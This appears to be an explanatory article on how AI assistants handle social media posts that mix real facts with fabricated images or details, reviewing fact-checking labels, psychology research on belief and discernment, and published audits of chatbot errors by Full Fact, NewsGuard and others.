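# How AI assistants should answer questions about fake posts built on real facts

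## What a fake claim built on real facts consists of

Misinformation on social media is often partly true. Someone takes a real product, company announcement or news event, adds an invented picture, quotation or detail, and posts the result as news. People who doubt such a post increasingly ask an AI assistant like ChatGPT or Grok about it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact says X users now very commonly reply to questionable posts with "@grok is this true?" A plain yes or no will be wrong about some part of a post that mixes fact and invention.

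Suppose two fictional companies, the watchmaker Aldermoor and the running-shoe maker Pellin, announce a partnership without naming any product. Two days later, a post shows a photo of a running shoe with a watch face set into its tongue. The photo was made with an image generator, and neither company has produced or planned such a shoe.

This post has five layers. The image shows the shoe. The caption reads "The Aldermoor Pellin One, in shops Friday". The credit line names Pellin's press office. It is an attribution to a source, which is a statement about who supplied the material, and here it is false and makes the picture look official. The real basis is the set of true facts that a fake post builds on, in this case the announced partnership. The implied claim is a conclusion that readers draw though the post doesn't state it. Most readers of this post would conclude that the two companies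 formed the partnership to sell the shoe.

A component claim is a single statement in a post, made in words or images, that you can check on its own. The shoe post contains at least four: the companies are partners, the shoe exists, it goes on sale on Friday, and Pellin released the photo. Only the first is true. The fabricated part of a post is whatever someone invented or altered, which here is the image, the sale date and the credit line.

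Implied claims are the easiest layer to miss. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a large survey of the media used in misinformation, found that misleading images often work by implication, leaving viewers to combine the text and pictures and infer the rest. *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025), a collection of 4,982 images that professional fact-checkers had examined, treats working out the claim as a separate task. Part of a claim may be in a post's text and part in the picture, and some of it may make sense only to a reader with the right background knowledge.

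### The main types

Dufour and colleagues sorted misleading images by technique. In a content manipulation, someone has altered or synthesised the picture itself. In a context manipulation, someone has attached a false statement about what the picture shows, often to an unaltered picture. In a text-based image, the claim is in the written words and the rest of the picture hardly matters. Posts need a somewhat different list, since a post can mislead without an image.

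- Generated image of a real event: a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window on a Ryanair flight, and a picture of the cabin window that circulated online was, as Full Fact reported, AI-generated.
- Altered photo of a real product: Dufour and colleagues reproduce a photograph of an airliner on which someone had replaced the words "Singapore Airlines". An altered image is a genuine photograph that someone has changed, as opposed to an image generated from nothing.
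- Out-of-context image, meaning a genuine, unaltered image that someone presents as showing something else: in another of their examples, the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore appears as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya.
- Invented detail added to a true story: a post that reports the Aldermoor and Pellin partnership correctly and adds a made-up price for a shoe belongs here, picture or no picture.
- True statements that mislead by omission: Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* gives the example of an unedited clip in which a group chants that it is protesting peacefully, while the full video shows the same group instigating violence.
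- Satire taken as fact: a recent fact-check listed beside Lead Stories' *Satire Policy* concerns "HTML2Shell", a programmers' joke about an internet security flaw that some readers might take for a real one.

A half-truth is a message that misleads by mixing true and false statements, or by leaving out facts that would change its meaning. The term therefore covers both the protest clip and the shoe post.

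Some posts are hard to classify. Dufour and colleagues describe an image that supposedly showed a zunzuncito, "the smallest bird in the world". The zunzuncito is the smallest known species of bird, but the photo shows a figurine of a chickadee. A reader would accept the post after checking only the sentence about the species, or reject all of it, including the true fact, after checking only the picture.

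The main concern here is posts that combine accurate facts with a fabricated or misused image or an invented detail. Omission and satire are included as related cases because a checker has to rule them out before calling anything a fabrication. To tell whether an image was generated, altered or taken out of context, the checker needs its provenance, the record of where it came from and what people did to it afterwards.

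### How much misinformation uses images

Dufour and colleagues found that about 80% of fact-checked claims were media-based in the most recent years of their data, which runs to November 2023. This is the most widely repeated figure on the subject. Their 83 raters reviewed 135,838 claims from English-language fact-checks, most of them published after 2016. A claim counted as media-based if removing the picture, video or sound would leave it incoherent, much less effective or without its evidence.

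The 80% figure covers all media combined. Images were the most common medium for most of the period, but video became more common from 2022 and by the end appeared in more than 60% of the claims that used media. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, cite the survey for the statement that about 80% of "online claims" combine text and media, with images the most prevalent. This leaves out the later rise of video. It also describes the sample too broadly, because the survey covered only claims that fact-checkers had chosen to examine and had found false or misleading, a much smaller and less typical set than everything people post.

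AI-made pictures were rare in these data until the spring of 2023. By the time collection stopped, they were nearly as common as conventionally edited photos among images with manipulated content. Context manipulations, which need only a misleading caption, were still the largest group.

Newer counts mostly cover AI-generated content of all kinds and do not separate out images. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) reported that 210 of 1,722 fact-checking articles from October 2025, or 12%, dealt with AI-generated content, a record at that point. A year later, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), such content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked. The two percentages do not form a trend because the organisations have different caseloads, but Full Fact's own count also rose. Newswav's *UK democracy under 'immense strain'* reports that the charity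 suspected AI involvement in four of its published fact-checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa studied 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages and found that 81.2% of the cases involving AI dated from January 2024 to March 2026 (Agência Brasil, 2026).

People still share images and videos out of context, alongside newer AI-made ones. EDMO (2026) recorded both kinds about the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. According to Newswav, Full Fact still considers the misleading use of genuine information more common than outright fabrication.

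Knowing that AI made a picture does not settle how false the resulting belief is. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examined 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 94 left people with a substantively false or misleading understanding, and the other 18 (16%) left them with one that was only narrowly inaccurate. The sample was not representative, so the 16% can't be generalized to all AI fakes, but it does show that some AI fakes create only narrow inaccuracies.

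### How fact-checkers label mixed cases

Fact-checking organisations have long needed words for claims that are neither true nor false. PolitiFact, an American site that rates political statements, uses a six-step scale called the Truth-O-Meter. Snopes, which began with rumours and urban legends, has a longer list of ratings. Meta sets the ratings that independent fact-checkers apply to posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *How fact checking works* describes this programme as operating outside the United States.

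| Label | Used by | What a reader learns | What a reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half True | PolitiFact | The statement is partly accurate but lacks important details or context | Which part is accurate |
| Mixture | Snopes | True and false elements are both significant | Which elements are which |
| Partly false | Meta | There are factual errors, but false key claims do not predominate | Where the errors are |
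| Altered | Meta | Someone edited or synthesised the image, sound or video in a misleading way | Whether the story underneath is true |
| Missing context | Meta | The post implies something false without stating it | What the missing fact is |

Mixed ratings are common. Chong, Tang and Tung (2025), in *MPCG*, collected 22,408 PolitiFact articles published up to March 2025. About 45% were rated "Mostly True", "Half True" or "Mostly False", with "Half True" alone accounting for 15%. For their experiments, Chong and colleagues merged PolitiFact's six ratings into three because the software they were testing could not distinguish neighbouring ones. This changed all 3,407 "Mostly False" statements to "False", so the data no longer showed that PolitiFact's raters had found some truth in them.

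A fact-check rating depends on how the claim is worded. Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings* says that a rating evaluates the specific wording of the claim printed at the top of the article, and acknowledges that a one-word assessment can mislead. For example, "Aldermoor and Pellin have released a shoe with a built-in watch" is false, but "Aldermoor and Pellin have announced a partnership" is true. Both claims fairly describe part of the same post, so a reader who remembers only the rating may attach it to the wrong one.

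The label's wording matters too, because it changes the impression of a reader who sees only the label. PolitiFact once had a rating called "Barely True", which it renamed "Mostly False" after complaints. Selby's *Introducing Mostly False* quotes one reader who objected that "Barely True" means a thing is true, and another who thought small elements of truth should earn no credit when the general effect was deceptive. The new name shifts the emphasis from what is true in a claim to what is false.

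Meta's "Altered" and "Missing context" ratings date from 2020 and came out of a similar frustration. Summer Chen, editor-in-chief of the Taiwan FactCheck Center, told Poynter (2020) that it had previously been hard to say whether the image, the caption or both were false in a Facebook post. Poynter's example of an image that fact-checkers could have rated "Altered", had the label existed, was a photo of Barack Obama shaking hands with the Indian prime minister Manmohan Singh, edited so that Obama appeared to be greeting Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani. With the "Altered" rating, fact-checkers can specify that the fault is in the picture.

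The rating still fits some fakes badly. Meta defines it as covering media that could mislead people about something with "no basis in fact". The shoe qualifies easily. The generated picture of the Ryanair window fits less well, since the incident happened and only the view of it is invented. An old but genuine photo of a Pellin shoe, passed off as the new joint product, would probably be rated "False", because Meta uses that rating for authentic images offered as proof of something unrelated. The choice of rating matters because, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, the company limits the reach of posts that fact-checkers rate false, altered or partly false, while posts with missing context generally get only a label.

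In Duke Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, accepts that reducing a complex check to a rating like "Half True" is subjective, but considers it a great service to people who will not read a 1,000-word article. That seems right for a label on a crowded page. An assistant answering one person's question has much less need to be brief, so it can write one sentence about the shoe and another about the partnership.

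A whole-post verdict is a single label, such as "false", applied to everything in a post. A negative verdict is a blanket dismissal when it rejects the true parts along with the false ones, as in answering the shoe post with "That's fake, ignore it" and not mentioning the partnership. Fact-checkers' archives may not help an assistant much in avoiding this. Geng and colleagues note that fact-checkers prioritise articles about false claims, so collections of their work are short of true ones. In the data that Cao and colleagues used to test automated systems, 78% of the 352 test claims were labelled "refuted" and only 2% "conflicting/cherry-picking", the category nearest to a mixed rating.

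### Terms for judging an answer

People rarely ask about a post in neutral terms. A false premise is an untrue assumption built into a question, as in "Why did Pellin put a watch in a shoe?" Any direct answer confirms that the shoe exists, even if it is careful about the reasons. Someone who has heard that the photo is fake may make the opposite mistake and ask why the two companies lied about working together, which falsely assumes that they lied.

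Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An assistant that says it is 90% sure of each of a hundred statements is well calibrated at that level if about ninety are correct, and overconfident if only sixty are. Since a post contains several claims, one answer may need several levels of confidence. For example, there can be strong evidence that a photo is synthetic, while the only evidence that no joint product is planned is the lack of news about one.

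Discernment is how much more a reader of the answer believes true claims than false ones. Suppose a reader rates true claims at 7 out of 10 for believability and false ones at 4, a difference of 3. If a warning lowers the ratings to 5 and 2, the reader is more sceptical of false claims, but discernment is unchanged because belief in true claims fell by the same amount. If the ratings fall to 3 and 2, the difference shrinks to 1, so the reader believes false claims less than before but is worse at telling them from true ones.

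## How the true part affects belief, and what dismissing everything costs

A good answer about the shoe post stops a reader from believing in the shoe without weakening her belief in the partnership. Researchers have studied why each is hard, but mostly with separate headlines or trivia statements rather than posts that mix fact and invention.

### Why a real basis makes a fake more believable

Part of the explanation is ordinary reasoning. Two companies that have announced a partnership are more likely to release a joint product than two companies with no connection. Someone who would have put the chance of an Aldermoor and Pellin shoe at one in a thousand last month might reasonably put it at one in twenty after the announcement, before seeing any photo. The partnership is weak evidence for the shoe. An answer has to correct the inference from "they are partners" to "they made this", and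 it can do that without casting doubt on the partnership.

Psychologists have also looked for a less rational effect, in which a true statement makes an unrelated false one more believable. Barchetti and colleagues (2022), in *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, named this the half-truth effect and tested it in two online experiments. They wrote short social media posts in the form "premise, therefore conclusion", using all four combinations of true and false statements. In one post, the true premise was that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses, and the false conclusion was that sustainability therefore means choosing the environment over people. Each participant read one post and rated how truthful and how honest it was on seven-point scales.

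The first experiment had 287 participants and used statements about sustainability. Posts that opened with a true statement got higher ratings than posts that opened with a false one, whatever came second. A falsehood after a true opening barely lowered a post's rating, and a true conclusion did not make up for a false opening. Participants then saw the post again with a counterargument added, and later rated the original a second time. Ratings fell for all four combinations, but posts with a true opening were still rated higher.

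The second experiment had 425 participants and used statements about genetically modified crops. At the first rating, the effect appeared only among people who scored low on "bullshit receptivity", a measure of how profound someone finds grand but meaningless sentences. People with moderate or high scores rated all four kinds of post about equally. Barchetti and colleagues had predicted this difference, reasoning that a true opening can reassure only readers who stop to judge it.

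These results are weaker evidence about fake posts than the name suggests. Participants rated the whole post, so a high rating for a true-then-false post could mean that they believed the false conclusion or only that they gave credit for the true premise. The researchers had also chosen false statements that people in a pretest already recognised as false, whereas people don't recognise a good fake. Both topics were narrow. The samples were slightly smaller than the 304 and 435 participants the researchers had calculated they needed, and there seems to be no published direct replication.

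McLennan's (2023) master's thesis, *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, reports contrary evidence. Participants in three experiments read trivia statements and later judged a new set, some of which reused part of an earlier statement. For example, a person who had read that the Nile flows northwards might then judge the claim that the Nile is the longest river in Asia. Participants called fully repeated claims true more often than new ones, a well-established result. They called partly familiar claims true about as often as entirely new ones, so a familiar "kernel of truth" did not measurably increase belief.

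McLennan varied how familiar the first part was, not whether it was true, so this isn't a failed replication of the half-truth effect. The experiments are closer to the shoe post in one respect, because many readers will have seen the partnership in the news before they see the photo. But knowing which way the Nile flows gives nobody a reason to place it in Asia, while a partnership does give some reason to expect a product. That expectation probably makes the shoe post more believable than any credibility carried over from a true first sentence, though neither set of experiments measured this.

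### What a picture adds

A photo can raise belief in a claim even when it proves nothing. *The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) describes the 2012 experiments by Newman and colleagues that demonstrated this. Participants saw celebrities' names and judged whether the statement "This person is alive" was true. Half the names came with a photo of the celebrity at work, and participants answered "true" more often for those names. A separate group judged "This person is dead", and the photos made them answer "true" more often as well, so the photos could not have been working as evidence.

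The leading explanation is processing fluency, which is how easily a person takes something in. A picture of a bowl of macadamia nuts makes a claim about macadamia nuts easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In one later study that King-Nyberg reviews, participants judged trivia statements again after 48 hours, this time without photos, and the statements that had originally come with a photo kept nearly all of their advantage. In another, photos affected judgements about little-known people more than judgements about people the participants knew well.

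King-Nyberg puts the typical size of the effect at about 0.20 standard deviations and warns that published studies may exaggerate it. This is a small effect, meaning that a random score from judgements made with photos would be higher than a random score from judgements made without them about 56% of the time. King-Nyberg's own six experiments, all with analysis plans registered in advance, found the effect again, but not for every statement, and for some statements adding a photo lowered belief.

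The photos in these studies were only loosely related to the claims. The picture of the shoe looks like direct proof, so its effect on belief should be much larger than 0.20. Showing that the picture is AI-generated removes the apparent proof, but the reader can still picture the shoe easily, so some of the belief may remain if the fluency explanation is right. This is a reason for an answer to address the shoe itself as well as the photo.

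Similarly, people rate statements as truer when they have encountered them before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) found that general warnings that some of the information might be false did not significantly change this effect, but cues about whether a particular statement was true or false did. Reminding the reader that the internet is full of fakes is therefore a poor substitute for saying which claims in the post are false.

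### Misleading posts with nothing fabricated in them

Readers can also reach a false conclusion from a post that is entirely genuine. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how 13,206 vaccine-related links affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They combined lab experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* illustrates their comparison with two posts: a false one about microchips in the vaccine, which fact-checkers flagged, and an unflagged factual article about a healthy young person who died after vaccination. The researchers estimated that unflagged content that encouraged doubt about vaccines lowered vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged misinformation.

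The factor of 46 measures total impact, which depends on both how persuasive each item was and how many people saw it. The unflagged content was less persuasive than the flagged falsehoods but reached far more people (MIT Sloan, 2024). For one reader looking at one post, the flagged falsehood is therefore more dangerous. The factor matters a great deal to a platform deciding what to show, but much less to an assistant answering a question about a single post.

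Based on the study, an assistant that only looks for fabrications will miss some misleading posts. The article about the death has accurate facts and a real photo, but it falsely implies that vaccination is likely to harm a healthy young person.

### How often people doubt something true

An assistant asked "is this true?" might reasonably guess that the answer is no. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) tested that guess on a random 10% sample of X users' public requests to Grok in January and February 2026, which contained 47,899 requests. After removing questioned posts that had been deleted or were themselves replies, they had 29,294 left, and they recovered at least one answer from Grok for 24,439 of those.

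Grok rated 40.0% of the answered posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on the remaining 2.1%. Of the 19,042 posts it rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. An assistant that replied "false" every time would have contradicted Grok on 40% of the answered posts and given an incomplete answer on another 20%.

These are Grok's verdicts, not established truth. As a check, Wack and Warren gave a sample of 600 cases to a second AI system, Perplexity's search-based model. When Perplexity's model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, although two models can make the same mistake. The 20% share of mixed verdicts may be somewhat high, because a Claude model sorted Grok's replies into categories, and in a test on 100 replies it chose "mixed" 21 times while two human coders chose it 14 and 19 times. The even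 split between true and false is more reliable. The true share was 53.2% when the researchers left out jokes and rhetorical questions, and 46.9% when they counted requests instead of posts, because false posts attracted more requests.

The mixed cases are the most relevant to half-truths. Perplexity's model reached a conclusion about the central claim in 167 of them and found it accurate in 100. If the model is right, calling each whole post "false" would wrongly reject the main point of most of those 167 posts.

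The even split may not apply to posts with doubtful pictures. Only about 5% of the answered requests asked whether an image or video was authentic. Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this", but someone who suspects a picture may be more likely to ask "is this real?" or "is this AI?". Their search would have missed many of those requests, which could involve a much higher share of fakes.

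Even so, true claims are far more common among the posts that people question than in fact-checkers' archives. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". The rules of Community Notes, X's crowdsourced system, create a similar imbalance. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming that questioned posts were accurate, but X does not display such notes under posts.

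### What warnings do to belief in true claims

Readers already tend to doubt news. Wack and Warren cite Pfänder and Altay's (2025) meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news.

They also cite survey experiments in which common remedies for misinformation increased that doubt. The 2022 experiments involved 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants in the treatment groups saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Each treatment had two versions, one typical of current practice and one the researchers designed to cause less distrust. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones.

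In the United States, five of the six treatments lowered belief in the false statements, and four of the six also lowered belief in the true ones. In Poland, too, four of the six made people more sceptical of true statements. The redesigned versions did no better overall than the standard ones. In Hong Kong, no treatment had a statistically significant effect, possibly because the sample was younger.

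Fact-checks were the only treatments that improved discernment in the American sample. The standard version, which drew attention to the politician behind a false claim, reduced belief in false statements about three times as much as it reduced belief in true ones. In Poland, however, fact-checks did not significantly improve discernment, and news coverage that stressed the threat of misinformation without putting it in context made discernment worse.

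When the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the helpful ones, so none of this shows that a single warning leaves people cynical. Someone who consults an assistant every day would see such warnings far more often, but the experiments did not test repeated exposure.

Teaching people to spot misinformation also doesn't have to make them doubt true claims more. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught some of their 749 American participants to recognise persuasion tactics such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. One group also read a reminder that a persuasive tactic does not by itself make a claim false. Average belief in true claims was nearly identical across all five groups, at 5.08 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale. The benefit was modest.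 The group that got both the tactics and the reminder was not significantly better overall at telling true claims from false ones than people who got no briefing, but it was significantly better on unfamiliar topics, by 0.42 points.

The reminder mattered for an AI model. Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and had it rate claims in the role of various American adults. With only the list of tactics, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 and its discernment halved, from 0.88 points to 0.44. With the reminder added, discernment rose to 1.96. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini improved even without the reminder. But an assistant that treats hype as proof of falsehood could easily reject the Aldermoor and Pellin partnership because the post about it reads like an advertisement.

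### What people infer from silence

Correcting only one part of a post carries a different risk, which is that readers may trust the rest more. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied how putting warnings on some false headlines affects belief in false headlines without one. They reasoned that a missing warning is ambiguous, since it could mean that nobody has checked the headline or that someone has checked it and found it true. Readers who assume the second meaning will trust unlabelled falsehoods more.

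In their first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines, while a control group saw no labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the control group rated false headlines 0.220. Participants who saw labels rated the labelled headlines 0.187 and the unlabelled false ones 0.229. Both changes are small, but the unwanted increase was about a quarter the size of the intended decrease. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing label meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

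The second study used a more conspicuous label and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The control group was willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. When most false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp, people were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped most of the true headlines "TRUE", the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, since readers could now tell that an unstamped headline was unchecked. People were willing to share 46.0% of the headlines stamped "TRUE", compared with 40.9% of true headlines in the control group.

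These were separate headlines, not parts of one post, but the same ambiguity can arise within an answer. If an assistant says only that the shoe photo is fake, a reader could take its silence about "in shops Friday" as a sign that the date is right. An answer can apply the same remedy by saying which claims are true, which are false and which the assistant could not check.

### When a fact-check calls a true claim false

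*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) measured how an AI fact-checker's mistakes affect people's beliefs. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked each person either whether they believed the headlines or whether they would share them. Some participants saw ChatGPT 3.5's assessment under each headline, some could choose whether to see it, some saw fact-checks by people, and a control group saw only the headlines.

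ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, confirming three, calling four false and giving uncertain answers about 13. Among people who saw its assessments, belief in the four true headlines it called false was 12.75 percentage points lower than in the control group, and belief in the two false headlines it was uncertain about was 9.12 points higher. Overall, the assessments did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

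The human fact-checks raised discernment by about 18 points, almost entirely by confirming true headlines. Participants believed true headlines 15.63 points more often, while their belief in false headlines hardly changed.

The analysis of ChatGPT's errors was exploratory and used very few headlines. In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna calls the model "now outdated" and notes that participants saw a single response and could not ask follow-up questions. Newer assistants can look up recent news, so their error rates will differ. The finding about readers depends less on the model's age because it concerns how people respond to a wrong verdict.

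The earlier paper *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) found in an experiment that confirming a true claim raised belief in it. People who read a fact-check affirming the claim gave it an average belief rating of 5.90, compared with 3.74 among people who had seen neither the claim nor the fact-check. Reading only the claim beforehand raised the rating to 4.31, so most of the gain came from the affirmation rather than familiarity.

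### The case against blanket dismissal

An answer that dismisses the whole post, such as "It's fake, ignore it," is short and hard to misunderstand. It also guards against what is often the more harmful error. Someone who wrongly believes the shoe is real may enter her card number on a fraudulent shop page, but she usually loses nothing by doubting the partnership. If the half-truth effect is real, confirming the partnership might also make the rest of the post more believable.

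Little evidence supports the last worry. Barchetti and colleagues tested uncorrected posts that joined a true statement to a false one with "therefore". They did not test answers that remove this link by confirming the partnership and then saying that the shoe is made up. Their advice to begin a correction with the false part concerns order, which is a separate question.

Dismissing the whole post is inaccurate, and DeVerna and colleagues found that people can lose belief in true headlines when an AI system calls them false. Dismissal also gives up the benefit of confirming the true part, and it can undermine the correct part of the answer. A reader told that the whole post is fake may then find the partnership announcement on Pellin's website. Knowing that the assistant was wrong about the partnership, she may reasonably wonder whether it was also wrong about the shoe. These experiments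 did not measure that loss of trust, but it is easy to see how it would happen.

A better argument for dismissing everything is that believing the false part can do more harm than doubting the true part, and sometimes this should shape the answer. If the post links to a shop that collects card details, the warning not to buy matters more than anything about the partnership. But the reader only needs to disbelieve the shoe and the sale to be protected from the shop, so telling her that the partnership is also false doesn't make her safer.

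The evidence for judging the true and false parts separately is indirect. None of these experiments used a post with a real basis and a fabricated image to compare how a blanket dismissal and a verdict on each part affect belief in each part. The argument combines results about headlines, trivia and general warnings, several of which were small or short-lived. The evidence is strongest for the value of confirming true claims, where the studies of sharing labels, human fact-checks and affirmations agree, and weakest on how long any of the effects last outside an experiment.

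## Where AI assistants go wrong on these posts

AI assistants in everyday use have called fake pictures of real events genuine, and have called genuine pictures old or AI-generated. Published tests contain far more errors of the first kind, partly because the testers asked mostly about claims they already knew were false.

### Fakes that assistants accepted

The largest set of examples comes from a trial that Full Fact began in February 2026. Shortly before publishing a fact-check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to three of Google's Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5, and asked again once the fact-check was online. In the first five months they found 39 major errors.

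Some of the clearest errors involved AI-generated pictures of real events. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all called the picture of the Ryanair cabin window real. After an arson attack on a Jewish charity's ambulances in Golders Green, London, in March, Grok described a fake image of burning ambulances as a real scene from the attack. Four of the five models accepted a fake picture of Earth as a photo from Artemis II, NASA's crewed Moon mission. Dismissing everything in these posts would also have been wrong, because the flight, the fire and the mission were real.

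Full Fact's list has 33 entries from before the fact-checks appeared and six from after. The 33 earlier entries divide by type of mistake as follows.

| Mistake | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a generated or edited image or video real | 14 | The Ryanair window |
| Giving real footage the wrong place, date or event | 10 | A fire in Glasgow described as one in Tel Aviv |
| Calling a scene from a game or television drama real footage | 2 | A video game clip of a fighter jet being shot down |
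| Rejecting something real or true | 2 | A real market fire called AI-generated |
| Making another false statement | 5 | An invented quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani |

The fact-checks often helped. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture rejected it after Full Fact published, and Grok corrected itself about the ambulances. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called the picture of Earth real. Grok's answers about Mamdani show how a correction can fix one component claim and get another wrong. Asked whether the British prime minister had banned Mamdani from the UK, Grok correctly answered no but added the invented quotation. When asked again after the fact-check, it dropped the quotation but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

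Two of the companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used an API, which is meant for software developers and does not reproduce what ordinary ChatGPT users see. It also objected that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google also objected to the use of the API, called the Gemini models out of date, and said its public website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. X did not respond.

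These objections limit what the trial shows about the consumer apps. A model that receives only a link may never have examined the picture, so its answer is little evidence of how well it recognises a fake when it has the file. But Google's retest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company ran it after Full Fact got in touch, when the fact-checks were probably already online for Gemini to find. Such questions are harder to answer before any fact-check exists.

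The age of the models may matter too. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 earlier entries, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the Google models, appears in only seven. Full Fact did not report how many questions it put to each model, so these counts can't be used to rank them.

The headline figure of 39 errors has the same gap, because it comes without the total number of answers. 39 errors would be alarming among 100 answers and much less so among 5,000. The figure also understates the number of wrong answers, since one entry can cover several models. The trial therefore shows that widely used models made these mistakes, but not how often.

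### Genuine pictures that assistants rejected

On 12 July 2026, US Senator Mitch McConnell's office released a photo of him with his wife in a rehabilitation facility. He had been out of public view for weeks after a fall. Some social media users called the photo AI-generated, and others thought it was from 2023, when he had also gone to hospital after a fall. Grok also dated it to 2023, describing it as "the exact same one from his April 2023 recovery".

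*Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, found no sign that the photo had been online before that day. Two digital forensics experts examined the photo and found no evidence of AI generation. Google's and OpenAI's tools, which look for markers left by the companies' own image generators, detected none.

The newspaper in McConnell's hand is better evidence of the date. It appeared to match the Washington Post's sports page for 12 July, which would rule out a photo from 2023. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University, one of the experts, said ordinary image compression, distance and viewing angle explained the blurred print that critics had treated as a sign of AI. He also warned that nobody can date a photo with certainty once it has been shared online, because sharing can change the stored information about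 when it was taken.

Grok's answer also had some basis in fact. McConnell fell in 2023, and pictures from that May show him in the same red checked shirt. Neither fact shows that the new photo is old, just as the Aldermoor and Pellin partnership does not show that the shoe exists. True background information can make rejecting a real post look as well supported as accepting a fake one.

In Full Fact's trial, assistants twice rejected something real. Grok denied that the political party Reform UK had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales, although it had. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated this after the fact-check appeared. The footage was real, but the post's caption made it misleading. Someone who asked only whether to believe the post would have got the right answer for the wrong reason, and would also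 have been told that a real fire was invented. A test that scores only the verdict on the whole post would miss this error.

An AI assistant can do serious harm by wrongly rejecting evidence of an atrocity. On the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 160 children and five staff. Several posts dismissed pictures of the attack as old material from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site, traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings to people who asked. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the case but covers only Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh. Those replies are the most likely to be right, so they do not show how Grok handled the footage in general.

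There is no good estimate of how often assistants reject real material. Full Fact chose claims it was already checking, and fact-checkers mostly check false ones. Measuring wrong rejections would take a large set of genuine posts that look suspicious, such as the McConnell photo.

### How often answers are wrong

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly audits how often chatbots repeat false claims. In January 2026 it tested eleven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on ten false claims from the news. They repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a later audit of ten false claims favourable to China, which chatbots repeated 24% of the time when asked in English and 33% in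 Mandarin.

Every claim in both audits is false, so an assistant that answered "false" to every question would get a perfect score. The audits measure how often chatbots accept false claims, but not whether they recognise true ones or how they treat the true part of a mixed post.

Assistants do better on settled subjects. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. The most common problems included presenting outdated information as current and giving a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In both cases, a statement that is true at one time or place is false at another, and out-of-context images mislead in the same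 way.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The paper's figures have changed across several versions. Indicator reported that an early version counted almost 1.4 million requests. The February 2026 version counted 1,671,841, and the September 2026 version, which has a new title and two more authors, counted 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren.

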